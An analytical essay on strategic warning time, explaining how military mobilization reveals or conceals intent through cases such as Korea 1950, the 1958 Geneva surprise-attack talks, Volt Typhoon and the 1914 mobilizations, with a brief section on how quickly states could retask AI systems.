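# Warning time and mobilization: when military posture reveals intent, and whether AI leaves any warning

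## Posture, intent and warning time

Warning time is the interval between when a state recognises that a rival is preparing to attack it and when the attack can begin. For most of modern history it existed because armies were slow. A government that wanted a war had to call up reservists, put divisions on trains and pile up ammunition near a border, and its neighbours could see much of this. If they saw no preparations, they could infer that an attack was probably not imminent. An AI system that a state could turn from civilian work to an attack raises the same issue, but it is much less obvious what a neighbour would see.

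### Posture, capability and intent

A state's posture is the size, location, staffing and readiness of its forces at a given time. The US Defense Department uses the term more narrowly, according to Bradford (2022) in *Global Posture*, to cover US forces and bases overseas and agreements with the countries that host them. Bradford adds that forces at home matter just as much to choices about using military power. They can matter more for warning, since an army may prepare to invade a neighbour without leaving its own country. By analogy, the posture of AI systems is which systems run where, under which safeguards and for which tasks.

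Capability is what the forces could do if ordered. Intent is what the state has decided to do with them or, because it often has not decided yet, what it is disposed to do. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), sorts rivals by their plans for the status quo. Expansionist states are determined to extend their power beyond their borders, and status quo states want only to keep their relative position. Opportunistic states fall between the two. They would like a change in their favour and may have plans for one, but will not act while they expect heavy losses. A spy with perfect access to an opportunistic government might find invasion plans and still not know whether an invasion was coming, because the government itself had not decided.

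Mobilized forces can leave the same doubt. Some governments prepare for war in the hope that the threat alone will make the opponent give way. Such a government may hold back a fully prepared force for weeks, according to *Strategic Warning* by Cynthia Grabo, who worked on the subject for the US Defense Department for 30 years. On 3 October 1950, China gave its first direct warning that it would intervene in the Korean War, and its troops first met UN forces on 26 October. Grabo thought that military reasons had probably delayed the intervention, but she conceded that even in hindsight she could not refute someone who held that Beijing had not yet made up its mind on 3 October.

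Analysts look for intent in posture mostly because the alternatives are worse. A speech requires no sacrifice, and as Yarhi-Milo explains, peaceful and aggressive governments can both take such actions, so they tell an observer little about which kind of government he faces. In the days before its attack of 5 June 1967, Israel sent several thousand soldiers on weekend leave, and its defence minister said publicly that the country would rely on diplomacy for the present. Both actions were part of a deception plan, and both required little sacrifice. JISS, an Israeli security think tank, recommends that analysts give the most weight to things that limit a government's later choices, such as irreversible deployments and equipment that takes years to buy, and much less to what officials say. Analysts are looking for diagnostic evidence, which is much more likely to appear if a state plans to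 attack than if it does not, or the reverse. A tank division near a border is diagnostic only if it would probably be somewhere else in peacetime.

Yarhi-Milo studied how governments judge a rival's intentions in practice, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. She examined three cases, covering British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Intelligence agencies tended to infer intentions from the rival's military inventory, which they had years of experience counting. Political leaders relied on their own theories about the rival and on vivid impressions, including those from meeting its leaders in person. She did not try to establish who was right, but her findings mean that analysts can see a change in posture as strong evidence of intent while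 the leaders they are supposed to warn give it little weight.

### The usable margin

Warning time is preparation time minus detection delay. Preparation time, or mobilization latency, runs from the order to prepare until an attack can begin. Detection delay runs from the start of preparation until the other side has seen it and judged what it is.

Analysts can detect preparations for an attack and still misjudge them. In June 1950, US intelligence interpreted the final North Korean preparations it did detect as exercises. It had not expected an attack, and according to Grabo it had also grown used to false alarms, because for at least a year about one report a month had given a date for a North Korean invasion.

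Decision delay is the time leaders take to choose a response once the judgment has been made. It depends on who has to agree. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, observes that some responses need only one official with delegated authority, while others need consensus or negotiation. In the extreme case, leaders never decide. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking in the West, and Hitler reportedly postponed the attack 29 times. Oster gave a week's notice of the real date, 10 May 1940, but by then the Dutch had heard so many warnings that they did not even put their forces on alert.

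Response time is how long the chosen response takes to work, for instance how long reinforcements need to reach the front. What remains after all this is the usable margin:

usable margin = preparation time − detection delay − decision delay − response time

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker needs 30 days to prepare, while the defender needs 5 days to notice and understand, 7 to decide and 14 to bring up its reserves. The margin is 30 − 5 − 7 − 14 = 4 days, so the reserves are in place four days before the attack can start. If the attacker cuts its preparation to 10 days, the margin becomes −16, and the reserves arrive more than two weeks after the attack could have begun. The defender still has five days of warning, but that is less than the seven it needs to decide. Proctor quotes John Bird, once the senior US intelligence officer for warning, as saying that warning that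 comes too late is not warning but "entertainment."

The other rows of the table show why it is wrong to conclude that 30 days is safe and 10 days is dangerous.

| Invented case (all figures in days) | Preparation | Detection | Decision | Response | Usable margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attacker | 30 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 4 |
| Fast attacker | 10 | 5 | 7 | 14 | −16 |
| Fast attacker, defender with troops close by and orders agreed beforehand | 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
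| Slow attacker, defender whose reserves must cross an ocean | 30 | 5 | 7 | 21 | −3 |

The defender in the first two rows needs 26 days in all, and any attacker who can get ready in less than that will beat it. A defender that needs only 8 days can live next to the fast attacker. What counts is the length of preparation relative to the time the defender needs, and a state worried about its warning can work on either side of that comparison. (It may not be free to do so quietly. Troops close by, with orders agreed beforehand, are a change of posture too, and the rival will be drawing its own conclusions from them.)

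The US Defense Department's dictionary, *JP 1-02* (2007), defines a similar term, "strategic warning lead time," as the time between receiving strategic warning and the start of hostilities, and divides it into a part before the decision and a part after it. In the first invented case, the lead time is 25 days, with 7 before the decision and 18 after. These figures measure only the time available. The usable margin also accounts for the 14 days the response needs, which leaves 4 of the 18.

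The relation simplifies reality in two ways. It treats deciding and responding as happening strictly one after the other, though under the dictionary's own definition some preparatory actions may start before the decision. It also assumes that the attacker strikes as soon as it can, but attackers often don't. Grabo cites Barton Whaley's study of 162 operations with a set date, in which about 44 per cent started late, most often because of weather or administrative trouble, and about 5 per cent started early. A late attack gives the defender extra days, but it would be unwise to plan on having them.

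Preparation time also depends on the attacker's starting posture, so an estimate of warning time that assumes troops are in their peacetime barracks is no use once they have deployed. The Soviet Union and its allies had largely completed their main deployments against Czechoslovakia by 1 August 1968, and from then on they needed little further preparation to invade. After Moscow reached a shaky political agreement with Prague, American analysts began to put less stress on the Soviet ability to invade, although the forces stayed in place and more were arriving. The invasion began on the night of 20–21 August.

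### Strategic and tactical warning

Warning specialists distinguish strategic from tactical warning but disagree on where to draw the line. Grabo's 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence* draws it by who can still act. Tactical warning means the attack is under way, or so close that the forces are already moving or beyond recall. It is for military commanders, who have almost no time left to redeploy. Strategic warning comes early enough for a government to take at least military and sometimes diplomatic countermeasures, and ideally to prevent the attack. Roughly, tactical warning gives minutes to hours, and strategic warning gives days to months. Even three hours is too little for political leaders to reach a new decision and carry it out.

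Other sources draw the line between strategic and tactical warning differently. *JP 1-02* puts it at the start of the hostile act. Jack Davis, writing for the Sherman Kent Center after the attacks of 11 September 2001, uses "tactical" for warning of specific threats and "strategic" for warning of the broader dangers against which a government should prepare. Some of the definitions that Proctor collected reserve "strategic" for threats six months to two years away. Proctor's longer study, *The Warning Renaissance* (2024), reports surprisingly little consensus among US intelligence agencies on how to define warning. He would drop fixed timeframes from the definitions, because what counts as timely depends on how fast the threat develops and when the people responding have to decide. That is a good reason to prefer Grabo's line, because it depends on whether a government can still act, which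 is also what the usable margin measures.

A state can foresee an attack and still have no immediate warning of it. The Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for about seven months from December 1944. They correctly concluded that the Soviets would attack the Japanese army in Manchuria, and that the attack could come at any time after 1 August 1945. It began around midnight on 8–9 August, and the army had no immediate warning.

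Grabo thought this was the usual pattern because the large, slow steps come first. Troop movements and supply build-ups may start weeks or months ahead, and no state can hide them entirely. The last steps are small, such as staff conferences, an issue of ammunition and a final order. There is often an apparent lull just before an attack, which observers will misread if they expect the evidence to keep improving as the day approaches. She ranked the judgments an analyst can make from most to least reliable: whether the enemy is preparing to attack, whether its preparations are complete, when they will be complete, and when it will strike.

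This makes early evidence especially important, but it is ambiguous because an army training for war and an army about to start one do many of the same things. In 1968, Moscow disguised its build-up as an exercise of its supply services. States have tried to reduce the ambiguity by agreement. A confidence- and security-building measure (CSBM) is an agreed rule meant to show that military activity is not preparation for attack. The best-known kind is advance notice of exercises, which the Stockholm Document of 1986 required in Europe. A notifiable activity is one large enough that the agreement requires a state to announce it. Commanders call an alert exercise, or snap exercise, without advance notice to the troops taking part, which makes it difficult to reconcile with rules that require notice.

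### What changes with AI

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can copy, run and retrain the model. An army moves by roads and railways that other states can watch. A model can be copied and run elsewhere while the original stays in place. The copy still needs inference compute, the chips and power used to run a trained model rather than to train it, and this equipment is physical and housed in buildings.

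For AI, the equivalent of mobilization is retasking, which means switching an existing model from one use to another by changing its instructions or safeguards, training it further, or connecting it to different systems. Arms control has a similar, older concept called conversion time, the time needed to turn a permitted item, such as civilian nuclear material, into a weapon. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) count AI among the technologies that are speeding up change in general. But the usable margin also depends on how fast the defender can respond. If retasking takes hours, the margin is negative for a defender that needs days. A defender that can also respond within hours may be no worse off than before, provided it can see the retasking happen, though it is far from clear whether it can.

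For both armies and AI systems, the question is what an observer can infer about a rival's aims from what its forces or machines are doing, and whether the observer can do so in time to act.

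## Why slow, visible preparation is evidence of intent

An observer who sees a neighbour's divisions in barracks and concludes that no attack is near relies on four premises:

1. An attack needs steps beyond the peacetime posture.
2. Those steps take longer than the defender needs to respond.
3. Outsiders can see them.
4. A state that is not planning to attack seldom takes them.

If all four are true, the absence of these steps is evidence that no attack is near. Most of that reassurance doesn't depend on the claim about peaceful states. An observer who knows that every attack needs weeks of visible work can relax when there is none, however often other states do such work for harmless reasons. How often they do it matters once the work begins, because it determines how alarmed the observer should be.

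### Weak points in the premises

Some attacks need almost no steps beyond the peacetime posture. A missile crew on alert can fire when the order comes, and a state that keeps its whole army ready for war has already done what its neighbours would do only in a crisis. President Eisenhower discussed surprise attack with his advisers after talks with the Soviet Union on the subject broke up in December 1958. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he said that even a government planning a massive surprise attack would have to prepare forces to move into the devastated areas if it wanted to secure the results, and that the United States could see those forces. His argument is good if the attacker wants territory, but weak if it only wants to destroy. For that case, Eisenhower fell back on the view that retaliation would make the attack senseless.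 He may have been right, but then the defender is relying on fear of retaliation rather than on warning.

Preparing an attack may take longer than responding to it in one decade but not in the next. An attacker can do the slow work early and in pieces, building a railway first and stocking depots years later, until only quick steps remain. But other governments can watch for the slow work, as they did in the late nineteenth century, when railway building was the subject of many diplomatic notes and much spying. Arthur Balfour wrote in 1903 that as long as Afghanistan had few roads and no railways, Russia could not use its superior numbers against any point vital to the British Empire. Russia chose a wider railway gauge than its neighbours, which made supply harder for any army crossing the border, including its own. A defender who sees a new line being built towards the frontier learns that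 future warnings will be shorter, though not when an attack will come, and has years to speed up its own response.

Attackers also hide their preparations, and a state with a good chance of winning has a special reason to try. Branislav Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* models a crisis in which a strong state wants its opponent to think it strong, so that it gets a better settlement, but would rather have been thought weak if war comes, so that it gains surprise. A strong state may therefore pretend to be weak while it bargains, so a rival's failure to show strength is not clear evidence that it lacks strength or resolve. The problem is less serious when inferring from troops in barracks that no attack is imminent, because holding back a show of strength is much easier than hiding the movement of an army.

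Hiding preparations also has drawbacks for an attacker, and rules on openness can add to them. Richard Darilek, in *East–West Confidence-Building*, says such rules put the attacker in a "double bind." It can comply and risk detection or a poorly prepared attack, or it can break the rules and give up surprise, for example by refusing an inspection, which is itself a warning.

The weakest premise is that peaceful states seldom take these steps. Armies hold exercises every year. Governments that fear an attack call up reserves to meet it, as some did in July 1914. In 1981 the Soviet Union staged large exercises near the Polish border, which Darilek describes as an obvious attempt to intimidate Poles who wanted reform. A government may also mobilize as a hedge. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation on crisis bargaining, uses a game-theoretic model to argue that this can be worthwhile because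 it leaves a state better prepared if deterrence fails.

An observer can do something about this by choosing which steps to watch, and two governments can do more by agreeing not to take certain steps. While the United States was preparing for the 1958 talks, Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, wrote to Secretary of State Dulles about such an agreement. In *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles*, he said that deployments or weapons production that violated it might be a reliable warning of attack. A government's promise to keep its tanks out of an area makes their presence there better evidence of intent, even though the tanks are no more dangerous than before. But observers may then relax about everything the agreement allows. Critics of the early European agreements asked what would happen if a state announced an exercise, invited foreign observers to it and used it as the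 prelude to a surprise attack.

### How much the evidence is worth

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of an attack in a given month is 2 per cent. Observers see preparations in 95 per cent of the months that lead to an attack and in 5 per cent of other months. Out of 1,000 months, 20 lead to an attack, and observers see preparations in 19 of them. They also see preparations in 49 of the other 980 months.

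That leaves 932 quiet months, of which only one leads to an attack. Seeing nothing therefore lowers the chance from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Observers see preparations in 68 months, and 19 of these lead to an attack, which is about 28 per cent. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same results:

P(attack | nothing seen) = (0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.001

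P(attack | preparations seen) = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.28

With these figures, visible preparations and their absence are equally strong evidence. Preparations are 19 times as likely to be seen before an attack as at other times, and their absence is 19 times as likely when no attack is coming as when one is. But attacks are rare, so an observer who sees no preparations can conclude that an already unlikely attack is almost impossible, while one who sees them must still weigh them against the long odds of an attack. In a crisis, when an attack is already fairly likely, the same sighting justifies far more alarm.

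| Invented case | Chance of attack beforehand | Preparations seen before attacks | Preparations seen in other months | Chance if nothing seen | Chance if preparations seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 28% |
| Attacker usually hides its preparations | 2% | 10% | 5% | 1.9% | 4% |
| Harmless preparations are common | 2% | 95% | 30% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Crisis | 20% | 95% | 5% | 1.3% | 83% |

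If observers see only one attack in ten coming, a quiet month leaves the risk almost unchanged, at 1.9 per cent. Frequent harmless preparations make quiet months rarer (687 in 1,000 instead of 932), though each is still about as reassuring as before. A sighting of preparations then raises the risk only to about 6 per cent. A state that holds exercises constantly, whether to train its troops or to wear down its neighbours' attention, therefore makes its preparations less useful as a warning.

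Even in the starting case, a 28 per cent chance of attack is hard for a government to act on. It is 14 times the usual risk, so a government might well bring up its reserves. But nearly three times out of four it would be responding to an attack that was not coming, and the rival would see the response. Counting troops also does not show why a rival that will not attack is mobilizing. Some rivals are preparing to defend themselves, others are trying to frighten someone into a concession, and a few are bluffing and would back down if anyone resisted.

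If an attack takes a month to prepare, the absence of preparations today is evidence only about the coming month, so observers need to keep checking. Suppose that every month carries an independent 2 per cent risk of attack. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then about 21.5 per cent, and ruling out an attack in the first month lowers it only to about 20 per cent.

Silence is even weaker evidence of what a rival wants in the long run, because a state waiting for an opportunity to attack looks, in most months, like one that doesn't want to. Suppose one state would attack in 2 per cent of months and another never would. With the figures of the starting case, the dangerous state is quiet in about 93 per cent of months and the harmless one in 95 per cent. An observer who first thought the two equally likely would, after a year without preparations or an attack, still put the chance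 that he was facing the dangerous one at about 44 per cent.

### Telling offence from defence by timing

Analysts also try to judge intent from the kind of weapons a state buys. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the case for this in 1978 in his work on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer often make its neighbours less safe. If defensive weapons differ from offensive ones, a state that is content with what it has can buy the defensive kind, and others can recognise that it is content. They also get warning of an attack, because an aggressor must first develop and deploy offensive weapons, which Jervis thought almost always took a fair amount of time. His argument is much like the four premises, except that the sign of intent is buying weapons rather than mobilizing, and the preparation takes years rather than weeks.

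It is hard to sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying, without success. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that the answer depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Anti-aircraft weapons can support an attack, even though they seem purely defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to come to them. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences over the battlefield. Forts can also help an aggressor. The German foreign minister reportedly said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border and France could not enter, the countries of Central Europe would begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies. Jervis accepted that no simple definition would work, but thought some weapons were much more useful for one purpose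 than for the other.

Looking at timing avoids much of the need to sort weapons into offensive and defensive. A tank division can invade a country or repel an invasion, and inspecting the tanks will not show which its owner intends. But if the crews are at home and the ammunition is in depots far from the border, the division cannot invade this week. An army that needs a month to move is less dangerous than one with identical tanks that needs a day. A committee of military experts at an interwar conference came close to this idea when it classed armaments as defensive if they could not move under their own power or could move only after a long delay. Jervis likewise listed slow mobilization among the reasons citizen militias are better suited to defending their own soil than to attacking someone else's.

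Comparing weapons, where it works, can give evidence about a state's plans for years ahead, which timing cannot. Also, slow mobilization is evidence of a state's aims only if the state could have mobilized faster. A country with poor railways mobilizes slowly whether it is peaceful or not. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, finds a related problem with judging states by their weapons. When defence has the advantage, all states have reason to adopt defensive forces, so a peaceful one must make large concessions to prove its motives. He concludes that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if others can tell offence from defence and neither has the advantage. By the same reasoning, a state that could keep its army ready to fight at a day's notice but chooses a month's notice gives its neighbours much better evidence of its aims than a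 state that can't mobilize faster. It also takes a bigger risk, because it will be slower to defend itself.

### Mobilization as a costly signal

A government knows that others are watching its army, and it may mobilize to be seen. Words are weak evidence of intent, so a government that really would fight has to do something a bluffer would be unwilling to do. James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways of doing this. Leaders can tie their hands, for instance by making a threat that their own public would punish them for abandoning. Or they can sink costs by spending money they will not get back whatever happens, and Fearon's example of this is mobilizing troops.

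Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that mobilization does both. The money is gone whatever happens, but it has also bought a better chance of winning, so a state that has mobilized has more to gain from fighting than it had before. In his model, one state holds a territory that a challenger may want. The holder does not know how much the challenger values it, only that the value lies between 0 and 1. The holder pays for its forces first. The challenger then leaves things as they are or pays for forces of its own. If it mobilizes, the holder gives way or resists, and if the holder resists, the challenger backs down or attacks. With m₁ for the holder's forces and m₂ for the challenger's, the chance that an attacking challenger wins is

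λm₂ / (λm₂ + m₁)

where λ measures the advantage of striking first, and a value below 1 means that it is better to wait for the attack.

The size of a mobilization can mislead observers about the risk of war. In one of Slantchev's numerical cases, the largest build-up ends in peace. The holder values the territory at 0.6 and mobilizes 0.25, and fighting costs the challenger very little. A challenger that values the territory at less than 0.36 does nothing. If the value is between 0.36 and 0.55, the challenger mobilizes less than 0.50, the holder resists and there is a war. If the value is higher still, the challenger mobilizes 0.50 and the holder gives way without a fight. The chance of war is 19 per cent at the outset and 30 per cent once the challenger has mobilized.

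The model also allows bluffing, which Fearon's models rule out. When fighting would do the challenger a lot of damage, the holder saves resources by mobilizing at a level of only 0.07. Any challenger that values the territory at 0.33 or more then mobilizes at 0.33, and the holder gives way. About 13 per cent of the challengers that mobilize would have backed down if the holder had resisted, but the other 87 per cent would have fought, so the holder doesn't take the risk and never finds out which kind it faced.

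Mobilization can itself make a holder willing to fight, and this is the most awkward result for anyone trying to infer intent. At the outset, the holder would rather give up the territory, which is worth 0 to it, than fight, because the best war it could fight is worth −0.02. Once it has spent 0.37 on forces, giving up leaves it with −0.37 and fighting leaves it with no worse than about −0.05, so it will fight if challenged. An observer who correctly judged the holder's intent before it mobilized would therefore be wrong about it soon afterward.

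In this model each side sees exactly what the other has mobilized. That assumption fits a state that is trying to coerce, since it wants its preparations to be seen, but it leaves out the state that wants surprise, which is the subject of *Feigning Weakness*. Theorists still disagree about why visible mobilization should make a threat more believable. Post and Sechser describe one group of theories that stresses the political and reputational damage of backing down after a public show of force, and another that stresses the shift in the balance of power. An observer who accepts the political explanation should look at how publicly a leader has committed himself. On the military explanation, it matters more whether the troops are ready to fight.

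Under the theory, an observer who sees a build-up can ask whether a government that did not mean to fight would have paid for it. A cheap parade is poor evidence of intent, because such a government might well pay for one. An expensive deployment is better evidence, but Slantchev warns that it may simply be preparation for war and send no message that could help to settle the crisis.

### Attacks that are fast or hidden

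The four premises fit an army that has to assemble in the open. They fit other kinds of attack less well, especially those that take little time to prepare or that outsiders can't see being prepared.

| | Outsiders can see the preparation | Outsiders cannot see the preparation |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | An army that must call up reserves and move to the border. Silence is good evidence that no attack is near. | Many cyber operations. There is plenty of time, but the defender does not know that it is running out. |
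| **Fast** | An army already deployed at the border. Observers see the last moves too late to do much about them. | Missiles on alert. There is almost nothing to see before the launch. |

A missile on alert looks the same the day before an attack as on any other day. On 15 August 1958, before American officials discussed surprise attack with the Soviet Union later that year, the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack reported that warning time was shrinking and that inspection alone could do less and less to lengthen it. The group, which was chaired by the chemist George Kistiakowsky and included General Curtis LeMay of the US Air Force, also found that signs of an enemy's intent would become "increasingly ambiguous" in the missile age. A panel of scientists had advised the group that even unlimited inspection would not be decisive. The panel had also considered agreements to slow missiles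 down artificially, which would give each side more warning but would be extremely complex to monitor and would favour whichever side broke them.

The conference opened in Geneva on 10 November. Experts from ten NATO and Warsaw Pact countries attended, according to a Moscow broadcast in the files of the CIA (1958). The chief Soviet delegate, Vassily Kuznetsov, said it was useless to consider surprise attack without some steps towards disarmament. The American government had defined the subject as technical safeguards, by which it generally meant inspection. The two sides never agreed on an agenda, and Press Association's *Conference at Geneva* reported on 18 December that they had adjourned without setting a date to resume.

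The quarrel over the agenda was partly about substance. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack had concluded that observation would not greatly reduce the threat unless the two sides also limited their forces. It had also thought that talks only about inspection were unlikely to achieve much. So the American delegation went to Geneva to propose something its own government's experts considered weak.

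Officials on both sides also came to consider inspection dangerous, because an inspector who can see whether a bomber is preparing to take off can also report its location to an attacker. Kuznetsov told reporters that the West wanted control posts on Soviet soil to gather military information, and that it was using the conference to prepare a surprise attack. Kistiakowsky, who had been at Geneva, privately told Eisenhower he had a similar worry about American forces. Inspectors would learn where the striking forces were, how ready they were and how the United States protected them. If the system then failed to give warning, the Soviet Union would have gained a great deal from it.

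Kistiakowsky's group still saw some value in inspection because it could reduce false alarms. A government with better information about the other side's forces would be less likely to respond to an armed missile fired by mistake with an immediate, all-out attack. But the group wanted the main effort to go toward making a massive surprise attack unrewarding, and considered it extremely important to make America's retaliatory forces less vulnerable. *Stability (1958)*, an American paper from that October, addressed the same problem with a mathematical model that compared the results of a surprise missile attack with those of the retaliation. Thomas Schelling later wrote in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* that the attention to surprise attack had changed how people thought about arms control. They now accepted deterrence as the basis of security and tried to improve it.

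Forces that can survive a first strike make warning less necessary. The usable margin matters because a defender normally has to complete its response before the attack begins, but a submarine can still fire back a day later. An attacker who knows this has little reason to strike, even if it could achieve complete surprise. Kistiakowsky had told Eisenhower that the experts saw no way to monitor missile submarines. This was a problem for an inspection system, but it is also why such submarines would survive a first strike.

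Nuclear forces would not automatically survive an attack. Albert Wohlstetter, who had advised the American delegation at Geneva, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the nuclear balance was precarious and that deterrence in the 1960s would take sustained effort and hard choices. Jervis later thought that submarine forces restored some of the evidence about intent that missiles had taken away. Land-based missiles can destroy either cities or other missiles, so an observer learns little from seeing more of them. Submarine missiles are poorly suited to attacking other submarines, so a state that wanted to disarm its rival would have to buy anti-submarine forces, which other states could do without. Jervis admitted that states have other reasons to hunt submarines, such as protecting shipping. This evidence again comes from what a state buys over several years, so it doesn't show whether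 the state will attack tomorrow.

Cyber operations are often slow, but the defender cannot see them coming. To shut down a power company, hackers have to get into its network, learn how its control systems work and prepare tools for them, all without the company noticing. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and investigators later concluded that they had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studied Russian operations against Ukraine, argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hackers must trade speed against the intensity of the damage and their control over it, so a hurried operation is likely to achieve less or escape their control. AI tools may be shortening this work, but its length never gave much warning to defenders who could not see it. For them, seeing no preparation is only weak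 evidence that no attack is coming.

A defender who finds an intruder in a network still has to work out the intruder's purpose, because spies and saboteurs need largely the same access. The choice of target can help. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport organisations. The agencies said that these targets did not fit ordinary espionage, and concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt the services in a future crisis or war. The British reasoned similarly in 1906 about Russian interest in a district of Persia, which they said would matter to Russia only if it wished to attack the Indian frontier or make Britain think that it might. In some of the American networks, the hackers had kept their access for at least five years. If the agencies were right about the purpose,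 the preparations were well advanced, though China may not have decided to attack.

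## Mobilization in 1914: a visible signal that hastened war

In 1914, the visibility of mobilization hastened war when it should have made watchful neighbours safer. No great power on the continent could fight a major war without calling up its reserves, and none could hide the call-up for more than a day or two. Governments watched one another closely and noticed most of the important preparations. Russia issued its first preparatory orders on 25 July, and Germany responded to the warning by declaring war on Russia on 1 August.

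### How an army mobilized

A European army in peacetime consisted mainly of officers and of conscripts doing their service. To mobilize, the government first recalled its reservists, civilians who had already served. They reported to depots, collected weapons and uniforms, and joined their units. Trains then carried the units to the frontier, a stage planners called concentration, and from there the army could attack. Van Evera (1984) notes in *The Cult of the Offensive* that this system let armies multiply their strength in two weeks. A state that started late might therefore face a much larger enemy for several days.

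Mobilization depended on timetables that general staffs wrote in advance. Luntinen's *French Information on the Russian War Plans 1880-1914* (1984) reports that in 1859, long before Russia had detailed plans, it needed six months to mobilize four army corps to guard its Austrian border. In 1882 it expected to be ready to fight 50 to 70 days after the order. The scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online gives the Russian General Staff's calculations for the last years before the war, which were much shorter.

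| Army | Planned mobilization time |
|---|---|
| Germany, against Russia | 12 days |
| Russia | 13–15 days in 1913, down from 16–18 in 1911 |
| Austria-Hungary | 16 days |
| Russian reinforcements from the Caucasus and Turkestan | 40 days |

France was about as fast as Germany. Its mobilization began on 2 August 1914, and its main offensive, in Lorraine, started on the 14th.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its Schlieffen Plan sent most of the army west to defeat France first, leaving the eastern border thinly defended. In the debate *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg explains that the whole point of the plan was to exploit Germany's faster mobilization. If Russia got a head start, Germany would have to divide its army and could no longer hope for a quick victory in the west.

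By 1913 Germany could no longer count on Russia mobilizing much more slowly than it did. In 1906 German intelligence had estimated that Russia needed 30 days to mobilize. Seven years later most of the Russian army needed only one to three days more than the German army, and Russian generals planned to attack before their mobilization was complete. According to a Bavarian diplomat in Berlin, the German General Staff expected to need four weeks to defeat France.

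### The doctrine that mobilization means war

In 1891 Nikolai Obruchev of Russia and Raoul de Boisdeffre of France, the generals who negotiated the Franco-Russian alliance, discussed how to respond to aggression by the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy. Luntinen reports that they agreed to mobilize immediately and to start the war on the first day of mobilization. Obruchev planned to send cavalry over the frontier to delay the enemy's mobilization.

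In August 1892, Boisdeffre told Tsar Alexander III that to mobilize was to declare war, because it forced the neighbour to mobilize too. He compared a country that let a million men assemble on its border without responding to a man who keeps his pistol in his pocket while someone puts another to his forehead. The Tsar replied that he understood it the same way.

The convention that the two generals signed that month required France and Russia to mobilize all their forces "immediately and simultaneously" if even one member of the Triple Alliance began to mobilize, in the translation that Roads to the Great War (2017) reproduces. The requirement applied whatever the other state's reason for mobilizing. The French war minister, Charles de Freycinet, was uneasy about the negotiations because he feared that France would end up in a quarrel between Austria and Russia, according to the French Ministry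 of Defence's *Alliance franco russe*.

Governments did not always treat mobilization as war. Krivopalov (2026), in *The Signaling Function of Nuclear Deterrence and Some Non-Obvious Historical Parallels*, counts six full or partial mobilizations of the Prussian and later German army between 1850 and 1913, three of which did not lead to war. In late 1912, during the Balkan Wars, Austria-Hungary called up 222,000 reservists. Russia chose not to escalate, Serbia gave up its claim to ports on the Adriatic, and the reservists eventually went home. The Soviet marshal Boris Shaposhnikov later wrote that "mobilization is war," but Krivopalov thinks this was true only of the confrontation between the two alliances in the early twentieth century.

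Even then, most of the armies could mobilize and wait. On 31 July 1914 Tsar Nicholas II promised the German Kaiser that Russian troops would take no provocative action while talks with Austria continued. France kept its frontier troops about ten kilometres from the border. These steps show that an army could stop at the end of its railway lines, but they are weak evidence of peaceful aims, because governments on both sides wanted the enemy to look like the aggressor.

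The German plan did not allow for a pause between mobilization and attack. The army's route to France went through Belgium, and it needed the railway junction controlled by the fortress city of Liège, with the tunnels and bridges intact. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, had written before the war that the advance would hardly be possible without Liège. He thought the army could take the city only by surprise, before the Belgians fortified the ground between the forts. Germany ordered mobilization on 1 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August, more than a week before its mobilization was due to finish.

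The Germans carefully concealed this part of the plan. A foreign observer who knew the timetables could have expected nearly two weeks between a German mobilization order and the first large attack, but that estimate would have been wrong for the one army for which the interval mattered most.

### The last week of July

On 23 July Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum over the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the Austro-Hungarian heir. Russia decided to support Serbia, and on 24 and 25 July its ministers approved measures for a "period preparatory to war," under rules the Tsar had signed in 1913. The measures were meant to let Russia mobilize faster once the order came, and the government hoped to keep them secret.

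Russia sent the orders by telegram between 4 p.m. on 25 July and 3.26 a.m. on the 26th. Berlin had its first reports early on the 26th. The Kaiser's representative at the Tsar's court had noticed that troops had broken off their manoeuvres at Krasnoe and returned to garrison, and that cadets had become officers months early. He concluded that Russia was preparing to mobilize. The German intelligence board agreed by 4 p.m. on the 27th, so detection took between a day and a half and two days.

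On the same day, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the German ambassador that the powers should build Austria "a golden bridge" out of the crisis. He may have meant it, but a Russian military document of November 1912 had recommended clever negotiations to lull the enemy while preparations went ahead, and Trachtenberg finds it unclear what Sazonov was prepared to offer.

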